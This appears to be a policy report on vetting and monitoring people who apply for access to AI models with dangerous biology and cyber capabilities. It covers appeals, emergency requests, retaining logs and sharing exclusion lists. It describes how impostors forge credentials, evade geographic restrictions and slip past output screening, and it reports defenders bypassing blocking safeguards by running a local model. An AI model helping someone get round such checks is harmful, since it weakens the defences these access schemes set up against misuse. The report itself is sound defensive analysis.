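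This conclusion holds only if supervision works extremely well. An *H* of 20 means the operators prevent 99.8% of the expected harm. At *p* = 1%, they must prevent at least 99.5% for the offer to be worthwhile. If they let through 1% of it, *H* is 100 and the threshold falls to 0.5%, which is below *p*, so the reviewer should choose the lower tier. The approving body should therefore test its operators with disguised harmful requests before it relies on them.

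For catastrophic capabilities, the body earlier required, at a minimum, independent confirmation of both the applicant's affiliation and the project. Access through an intermediary is consistent with that rule if the people operating the model have met it themselves.

### Who lacks the usual proof

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish figures on which kinds of applicant they refuse, so the evidence comes from eligibility rules and, less reliably, individual complaints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, its specialised biology model is open to approved organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements, and academic laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate plan. For its broader biology programme, OpenAI asks organisations to confirm that they have controls such as channels for reporting misconduct, separation of duties, and a named person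 responsible for insider threats. An institute with a dozen staff may have too few people to separate duties.

The complaints come mainly from OpenAI's community forum. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan writes that the university has no institutional account to apply through and no budget for one, so researchers pay for their own. The model had blocked a question about acidity changes inside infected cells. A doctoral student in immunology at a US university, whose department pays for a personal account, objects that individuals cannot apply. Another contributor worries about scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to equipment and software is already unequal. In a second thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user has the impression that the programme is open only in the US or is hard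 for individuals to join.

Nobody has verified these accounts, and people without a problem rarely post. Most of the accounts also describe blocked requests or ineligibility, not a reviewer's decision on an application. But the virologist and the student both say they belong to universities. They lack a contract between their university and OpenAI, rather than an affiliation.

### Do unaffiliated people need these tools?

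Feldman and colleagues see little reason to give independent access to tools that could design agents with pandemic potential to people who have no institution and are not doing advanced biological research. They compare such access to unsupervised work with live pathogens. A design usually has no practical effect until somebody tests it in a laboratory. Laboratory work requires an affiliation or a formal collaboration, so somebody with neither could do little legitimate work with the output.

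This is a strong argument for the most dangerous design tools, but Feldman and colleagues explicitly distinguish those tools from general-purpose language models, which have many legitimate uses for people without a laboratory. The forum complaints are about general models that refused to debug code or proofread a manuscript. The argument is also no reason to exclude someone who has an institution but no corporate account. If a computational biologist designs something at home for a collaborator to test, the collaborator's institution can sponsor her.

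If only well-funded institutions in a few countries can use the best models, their lead over everyone else will grow. Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted tool can widen access because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the model. But their interviewees warned that some foreign scientists would struggle to use a platform run by the US government. Feldman and colleagues' scheme works only if developers do not release the tools openly, so the people it excludes could not download them instead.

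**Privacy.** TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reports that when Anthropic introduced passport and selfie checks, some users feared the company might keep their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal obligations, does not train models on it, and shares it only with its fraud prevention partners or when a valid legal process requires it. The legal exception matters to a scientist who fears her own government. Intermediated access can help her because the operator is responsible for how she uses the model and the AI company may not need her passport, but she still has to trust the operator with her project.

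Shared exclusion lists, which Feldman and colleagues propose as a way to stop misusers from moving to another host, could make both problems worse. If a host listed everyone it had refused, one slow personnel office could shut a genuine researcher out of every tool. The lists should include only people who have demonstrably misused access or deceived a host.

For the most dangerous tools, an approving body can reasonably require an institution to take responsibility for the work, but it should not require that institution to be a large customer or the applicant's employer. For less dangerous tools, it should accept individuals based on evidence about them.

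### Alternative evidence

An applicant who lacks the usual document needs another way to support the same claim. The reviewer can accept a substitute from someone who has first-hand knowledge, whom the reviewer can contact independently, and who could easily say no when asked to confirm the claim.

| Applicant | What is missing | What can replace it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | An employer | Co-authors at known institutions, or a software company that received her vulnerability reports | Whether anyone oversees the work now |
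| New firm | A record of past business | A client who confirms the contract, or the founders' former employers | Who funds the firm |
| Institute in a country with a poor business register | A reliable entry | A foreign funder, the health or agriculture ministry, or a partner laboratory | Whether this applicant works there, unless the reviewer asks |
| Person without an accepted ID | A current physical photo ID | A digital ID whose signature the body checks itself, or an in-person check by a trusted referee | Affiliation and purpose |

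The last case covers more people than it might seem, because Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs. A company has good reason to reject a picture of a card on a phone screen, which is easy to fake. But a signed digital ID can be stronger evidence than a photo of a plastic card if the company checks the signature directly.

On OpenAI's forum, the virologist suggests institutional web pages, staff cards and email addresses. The doctoral student suggests a yearly review with a background check, transcripts, grant numbers, an automatic search for publications and a questionnaire. Grant numbers and publications are the most useful of these, because the reviewer can look them up without the applicant's help and ask the funder or a co-author about the applicant. The university would have to confirm a transcript, and anyone with an ordinary language model could complete the questionnaire.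 The student acknowledges that background checks would be easier for US citizens than for colleagues abroad.

Proof that an applicant is a scientist does not show what she will do with access. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing The New York Times, describes researchers who evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they meant harm. When an applicant has strong credentials but an unclear project, the body should limit access to tasks it understands.

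### Reasons for refusal

The body can help an honest applicant fix the application by naming the unconfirmed claim and the kind of evidence that would settle it. It can leave out the flaws it saw in a document, the databases it searched and the weight it gave to each item, since those details could show a forger how he was caught.

The researcher could receive a message like this: "We confirmed your identity but not your current post or your project. We have not found that you were dishonest. We can reconsider if your institute, your funder or a collaborator at an established institution confirms both. Please tell us who could do this, and we will find their contact details ourselves." A forger who received this message would learn that he needs a real institution to vouch for him, which he could not easily arrange. If the message also mentioned that the institute's letters normally carry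 a reference number, he would know to add one next time.

The body should also tell the applicant whether it could not confirm a claim or whether a rule excludes her whatever she proves. Otherwise, someone who is ineligible because of her country or because she has no supporting organisation will waste weeks collecting letters. When the reviewer suspects forgery, he can give a shorter explanation, but he should still tell the applicant that she may appeal.

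### Appeals

Feldman and colleagues leave each host that adopts their scheme to handle appeals. OpenAI's biology application form gives the company sole discretion to suspend or end access and mentions no appeal. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned accounts, in addition to the help form and the chance to reapply described earlier. An applicant who reapplies can submit better evidence, but the same reviewer might make the same mistake again.

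An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and has authority to change it. That person should decide whether the reviewer made an error on the evidence he had and whether any new evidence changes the result. The applicant should be able to point out, for example, that the reviewer wrote to the wrong department. The body should set a deadline for its answer and keep any partial access in place until then, unless it has found signs of misuse.

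Impostors will appeal too, since they lose little by trying. The person who hears the appeal should therefore see all linked applications, confirm new evidence through independent channels, and not give way to persistence. Successful appeals are one of the few ways the body can learn that it wrongly refused someone. If most of these appeals come from small institutes abroad, the body has found a fault in its checks.

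### An applicant who pleads an emergency

Safeguards can obstruct genuine urgent requests. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

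Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower tiers now cover incident response, but even Anthropic's two-day target may be too slow during an attack. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over one weekend. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait longer than two days for the Mythos models, which Anthropic provides about five business days after approval.

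A company under attack can get help sooner from a security firm that already has managed-service approval. However, the person asking for help may be the intruder. Someone who controls a company's network may also control its email, so a code sent to a company address proves little. The firm should call a named officer on a number it had before the attack, and should start by analyzing the logs, which does not require developing exploits.

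Some organisations have arranged access in advance for outbreaks, too. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it was widening access to its biology model for selected US government and allied partners in public health and biodefence. But an outbreak may begin where nobody has such an arrangement.

Suppose the livestock virus appears in the researcher's region a month after she was refused access. On a Friday evening she asks for full access that night, because her test may not detect the new strain. Her institute has still not replied. The reviewer could decide as follows (the figures are again invented).

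1. **Confirm the emergency independently.** He calls the national veterinary authority on a number from a government directory. The duty officer confirms the outbreak and says that the institute tests samples for the authority, but she does not know the researcher.
2. **Keep urgency separate from honesty.** The outbreak makes a working test more valuable, but an impostor could have read about it in the news. If the body's records show that false applicants plead an emergency three times as often as genuine ones, the upper estimate of *p* rises from 1% to about 3%.
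3. **Find the part that cannot wait.** The researcher needs new primers, the short pieces of DNA with which the test recognises the virus. An expert on call agrees that this is the urgent step and finds that the ordinary model refuses it. Nothing in the task requires changes to the virus itself.
4. **Compare the options again.** If the emergency makes every benefit ten times as large, the threshold for full access rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, still far below 3%. The threshold for intermediated access rises from 2.4% to 20%, so that option is now clearly acceptable.
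5. **Grant only the urgent task.** A second person signs off, as for any high-tier decision. An approved operator designs the primers that night, and another expert reviews them. The operator sends them to the veterinary authority's laboratory, not to the researcher's address, so an impostor would receive nothing, while a genuine researcher can use them through the authority. The permission covers this task and ends after 48 hours.
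6. **Return to the original application.** On Monday the reviewer asks the authority to put him in touch with the institute's director. If the director confirms her post and her project, that answer replaces the earlier silence. Even after allowing for the urgent plea, *p* falls to about 1 in 15,000, which is low enough for full access without any emergency. If the director does not reply, the refusal stands, and she can ask for intermediated access again when the next task comes up.

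## Monitoring after approval and acting on a false credential

Once a user has access, the approving body can see what she does with it. This helps most with judging her purpose, which no check can confirm beforehand. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other cyber safeguards.

Ordinary use is only modest evidence of honesty. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reviewer puts *p*, the probability that a user's claims are false, at 1% when access begins. In the first month, 95% of genuine users keep to their declared project, and so do 60% of impostors, who have reason to behave well at first. A month of use that fits the project then lowers *p* only to about 0.6%. The reviewer can't apply the same reduction every month, since an impostor who is patient for one month can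 probably be patient for several. A month that includes work outside the project raises *p* to about 7.5%. The user is still probably honest, so the reviewer should ask her about the work before drawing conclusions.

Monitoring can also reduce *H*, the harm from a false approval, if the body ends access in time. In the earlier example, *H* was 10,000 for full access and the threshold was 0.01%. If monitoring prevented 90% of that harm, the threshold would rise to about 0.1%. To justify full access for an applicant with a *p* of 1%, monitoring would have to prevent more than 99% of the harm, which is difficult for a system that reacts to what users have already done. Monitoring can support limited access for someone with an unconfirmed claim, but it will seldom justify full access to the most dangerous capabilities.

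### Comparing use with the declared purpose

In Feldman and colleagues' proposed scheme, institutions vouch for their researchers in the first tier, and the tool's host monitors them in the other two.

The second tier screens outputs. As the tool generates sequences, software compares them with those of known pathogens and looks for signs of hazardous function. A match leads to an inquiry unless the user's declared project justifies it. The host logs the activity and can freeze the output while a person reviews it.

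For example, a researcher developing an influenza vaccine may generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, and the reviewer sees that they fit her project and lets her continue. If a user who declared work on mitochondrial genomes generates similar sequences, the reviewer looks more closely because the declared work doesn't explain them.

The third tier compares a user's behaviour over time with the declared purpose. Several flagged outputs, unusual access patterns or drift from the stated research may together trigger a review, even if none would alone. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the case before the host suspends or revokes access. They take this from banking, where an alert starts an investigation and the payment may still go through. They acknowledge that hosts will have to tune the alert thresholds through experience.

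Simpler monitoring may catch some misuse too. Several people Carter and Butchello interviewed suggested watching the number and pattern of a user's queries, and the heaviest users could face extra verification. A few participants raised the possibility of a link to law enforcement. Carter and Butchello consider many monitoring methods underdeveloped.

These comparisons work only if the declared purpose is specific. Almost no virology query would contradict a declared purpose of "virology research". At approval, the reviewer should therefore write down the organisms, functions and volume of use he expects. For the livestock virus researcher, that might be one virus, a search for stable regions of its genome, and a few hundred queries a month.

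### What monitoring cannot do

Monitoring can't undo a disclosure. Freezing an output helps only if the host does it before the user sees the result, and revoking access later doesn't remove what the user has already copied. The host can't freeze outputs or revoke access once a model has been downloaded, and Carter and Butchello note that users can also remove any safeguards built into it.

Monitoring also cannot detect misuse that looks like the approved work. An impostor who declared influenza vaccine research would trigger the same flags as a genuine researcher, and the reviewer would clear him for the same reason. In cybersecurity, an authorised attack on a client's system may look identical to an attack on a victim's. The host may be able to see which system the user is testing, but the logs don't show whether the owner consented. To check, the host can ask for the written authorisation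 for a sample of tests and confirm it with the owners.

Output screening may also fail to flag a dangerous new design. Feldman and colleagues point out that comparison with known pathogens inherently misses designs unlike any in the database.

### Who keeps the records

To find patterns, a host has to keep records of what users do. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each attempt may look harmless by itself.

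Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models be retained for 30 days, including for most business customers who previously had none of their data stored. By default, its staff cannot read the conversations, but a small group of reviewers may do so in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

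The Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention, but Anthropic allows organisations with an exemption to use it for internal work with no data stored. Thirty days of retention may be too short for investigating a false credential, because a host that discovers a forged letter after four months will usually be able to read only the last month of use.

Many companies in regulated industries object to having a supplier store their data, so both AI companies have developed alternatives:

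- **Anthropic.** In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated systems search recent activity for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic planned to roll the system out in phases and make it broadly available in autumn 2026.
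- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across interactions. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. Customers can investigate using their own records and share content with OpenAI if they want to appeal.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer that keeps its own logs also has to staff the alert queue. A bank can do that, and its staff may understand an alert better than an outsider would. But if the customer is a front organisation, the alert goes to the people it is about, and they also control the evidence. OpenAI's signal at least lets OpenAI act, though the company can't see what the customer did. An approving body should therefore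 offer customer-held logs only to organisations whose affiliation and ownership it has confirmed. The contract should require them to preserve logs on request and show the relevant parts to an agreed reviewer, and should let the body suspend access if they refuse.

### Renewal and staff who leave

The facts behind an approval may change. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, but its programme page gives no renewal date. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms, like its biology terms, require customers to report changes. According to the Telugu version of OpenAI's application form, failing to do so is a material breach. This gives honest customers a reason to keep the company informed, but the company can't rely on it to find impostors.

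The approving body should set each approval to expire, perhaps after six months for the highest tiers and a year for lower ones. A new employer, project or owner should prompt an earlier review. At renewal, the reviewer should check the credential with its issuer again, because a user who lied the first time will readily say that nothing has changed.

Renewal can also cut off honest users. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* reports being stuck at "Retry verification" despite an earlier approval. Nobody has confirmed the report. The body can reduce the problem by starting renewal well before the end date. If the issuer is slow, the body can briefly extend access for users in low tiers, and those in high tiers can work through an approved operator.

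Someone who changes jobs may keep a working login for months. The safest arrangement ties access to the employer's sign-on system, so that closing a work account also ends access. Personal accounts need a separate check. The body should require employers and sponsors to report departures within a few days, and periodically send them a list of their active users to confirm. It should also ask who has taken over as administrator, since the person who left may have been responsible for removing users who leave.

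### Signs of diversion

Some patterns suggest that an approved user has let others in, but each can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions from two distant places within an hour | A company network that routes traffic through another country | Whether the devices are the same, and how the employer's network is set up |
| A sudden rise in volume, or use at all hours | An automated analysis | What the job is and whether the project needs it |
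| Requests on many unrelated subjects | A new project that she has not reported | Whether the employer knows about it, and who else uses the account |
| Traffic that resembles customers' requests | An internal tool with many users | What the tool does and who can reach it |

The last row matters because an organisation can divert its access to customers by building it into a product. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* tells organisations to reserve the workspace for internal security work and keep customer traffic out of it. Anthropic may remove an organisation that uses its access to serve customers without explicit approval.

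A host can also ask about diversion directly. Under the US screening framework for synthetic DNA, as described by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers ask customers who order sequences of concern whether they will pass the order on to anyone and, if so, assess the recipient's legitimacy too. Customers can lie, but honest ones may mention a collaborator whom the reviewer should also check.

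### Responding to a suspected false credential

Under its cyber terms, OpenAI may suspend or end access, demand more documents or impose new conditions. The terms do not set an order for these measures. The order matters, because a user who learns of the suspicion too early may copy more material or delete logs. A workable sequence is:

1. **Suspend the affected access.** A person should decide this, and should pause only the permissions that depend on the doubtful credential. The host has to end open sessions and disable access keys as well as block new logins. It should tell the user that a check is under way, without accusing her.
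2. **Preserve the records.** The host stops automatic deletion and keeps the original file, the application, the reviewer's notes and the usage logs. If the customer holds the logs, the host demands their preservation in writing. For DNA suppliers, ASPR's *SynNA Companion Guide*, from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends keeping records of follow-up checks and the reasons for filling or denying an order.
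3. **Ask the issuer independently.** The reviewer finds the contact details afresh, since the first reviewer may have used a false number, and sends the complete document for the issuer to compare with its own copy.
4. **Separate clerical error from deception.** The user gets a chance to explain, and the reviewer checks her explanation with someone else. A wrong date may be a typing mistake. If someone did alter the document, he also needs to find out whether it was the user or, for example, an agent who applied for her.
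5. **Review what the user obtained.** An expert reads the outputs, starting with any that the software flagged. If some logs are gone, the expert should assume that the user obtained whatever her access allowed in that period.
6. **Find linked applications and sponsors.** The host searches for shared devices, payment details and documents, and looks again at everyone the same sponsor has endorsed.
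7. **Decide on revocation.** Someone who took no part in the original approval restores, narrows or revokes the access, and records why.
8. **Notify those at risk.** They may include the person or institution whose name the forger used, the owners of any systems attacked, and the authorities.
9. **Correct the check that failed.** The host also repeats the corrected check on other users who were approved in the same way.

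If the outputs point to immediate danger, the host should warn people as soon as it has secured the records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. An early warning can give the known facts and leave the cause for later. The forum also advises companies to test their procedures and get to know outside contacts before an incident.

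### A genuine document

Suppose the director of the small institute eventually confirmed the livestock virus researcher's post and project by telephone, and the researcher received full access. Six months later, a new reviewer handles her renewal and sends the institute her original letter. An administrator replies that the institute has no record of it.

The reviewer pauses her access, preserves the logs and tells her that he is checking a document. He gets the director's number from the national veterinary authority. The director explains that he wrote the letter at home while on leave and never filed a copy at work. He finds the letter on his own computer, and the text matches. He also confirms that she still works on the project. An expert looks through the past month's use and finds only work on the diagnostic test.

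The administrator's account of the records and the researcher's account of the letter were both true. The reviewer restores her access on the third day and notes in her file that the letter is genuine. Since he has not yet notified anyone else, he has no accusation to retract. He also changes the renewal procedure so that inquiries about a letter go to the person who signed it as well as to the office. The pause delayed her work by three days, but an approved operator could have done it in that time if it had been urgent.

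### A forged document

A user of a hosted protein design tool is approved after saying he works on mitochondrial genomes and providing a letter from a university's biosafety officer. Seven weeks later, the screening software freezes several of his designs that resemble influenza surface proteins. He says he is helping a colleague with a vaccine but won't name the colleague.

The host suspends his account and preserves the last 30 days of logs. It has already deleted the logs from the first 19 days. The reviewer finds the biosafety officer in the university's directory and sends her the letter. She issued a letter with that reference number, but to another researcher for a different project. That researcher has never heard of the user. A clerical error is unlikely, because both the name and the project were changed in a letter the user presented as his own.

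An expert finds that the user received four similar designs before the software froze the rest, and the host cannot take those four back. Two other accounts used the same payment card, and the same university administrator endorsed all three users without meeting any of them. The host suspends the two linked accounts while it checks them, and accepts no new endorsements from the administrator until it has rechecked the old ones. It does not suspend the university's hundreds of other researchers, because the administrator's carelessness is not evidence against them.

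A second person at the host revokes the user's access. The host tells the biosafety officer and the researcher whose letter the user altered, reports the designs to the authorities, and warns DNA suppliers. The warning may not reach every supplier that could make the designs. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

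Finally, the host finds out how the letter passed review. The first reviewer had called the right office but asked only whether it had issued a letter with that number. The host now sends issuers the full text of each letter, including the letters behind earlier approvals that were based only on a reference number.

### Why a refused applicant can try elsewhere

The forger could send the same letter to another host the next day. Each host decides alone and normally doesn't know whom the others have refused or removed, so the forger only needs to find one with weaker checks. Feldman and colleagues add that hosts may hesitate to revoke access when they are unsure whether a violation occurred or fear losing business to a competitor.

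Applying elsewhere is not a sign of dishonesty, though. In the thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a contributor whose verification had failed says he asked for a refund and switched to another service. Genuine researchers who get no explanation have good reason to do the same.

Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share exclusion lists. A host that revoked access for misuse would enter the person or institution in a registry that other hosts could consult. An institution that lost the trust of the main hosts would effectively lose access to biological AI tools, so institutions would have a strong reason to supervise their researchers. The proposal is modelled on banking, where institutions have authorised ways to exchange information about suspicious customers.

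### How companies share information now

AI companies already have one channel for sharing information about threats, the Frontier Model Forum. All its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the forum has tested sharing among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members may share information about potential threat actors.

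A forged application could reasonably count as an attempt to gain unauthorised access, but an honest applicant's unanswered letter could not. Under the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum limits recipients to a set of safety and security uses, which include profiling threat actors and detecting unauthorised access. These uses do not include deciding on a named person's application, so a company may be able to investigate a name it receives but not be free to refuse the applicant on that basis. The channel also leaves out the university laboratories that host many biological tools. The Forum plans to include non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

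DNA suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium also share a protocol that covers keeping records, refusing orders and reporting them, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The consortium tests suppliers' screening when they join but does not require a retest. A report to the authorities may not reach the next supplier the customer tries.

### Objections to shared exclusion lists

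A shared list reveals to competitors that somebody applied for a sensitive capability, and perhaps what the project was. A leak could expose an honest scientist's research or damage her career. Hosts can limit these privacy risks by sharing only what another host needs to recognise a false application, such as the forged document's reference number, and by deleting entries after a fixed period.

Rivals that jointly refuse to serve someone may break competition law, depending on the country and the form of the agreement. A shared list of people to refuse could also be used to exclude a rival's researchers. The Frontier Model Forum says its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but they cover a narrower exchange of information. It is safer for hosts to share facts and decide separately whom to serve. Even then, according to the Forum, companies share less when the law is unclear or they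 fear liability.

Sharing a list of applicants labeled deceptive also spreads its errors. Suppose each of five hosts wrongly labels 1% of honest applicants as deceptive, and an honest researcher applies to all five. If the errors are independent and any label excludes her everywhere, her chance of losing access to all five tools is about 5%. Without sharing, she would lose all five only if every host wrongly labeled her. The worst error would be listing a victim of identity theft. In the Murcia case, a list of the names on the applications would have excluded the people whose identities the suspect allegedly used, but not the suspect.

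The scheme by Feldman and colleagues allows each host to handle its own appeals. If hosts do so, it is unclear who corrects a shared entry. The host that made the entry has the evidence, while a host that relies on it may know only the listed person's name. That person may not learn why a second host refused her.

Given these objections, hosts should not automatically refuse anyone because of a shared entry. An entry should record only established deception or misuse, and a host that receives one should make its own checks. The host that adds an entry should tell the person, offer an appeal to someone who was not involved in the original decision, and send any correction to every host that received the entry. Hosts should also publish how many entries they add and how many they withdraw as mistakes. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes, according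 to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).
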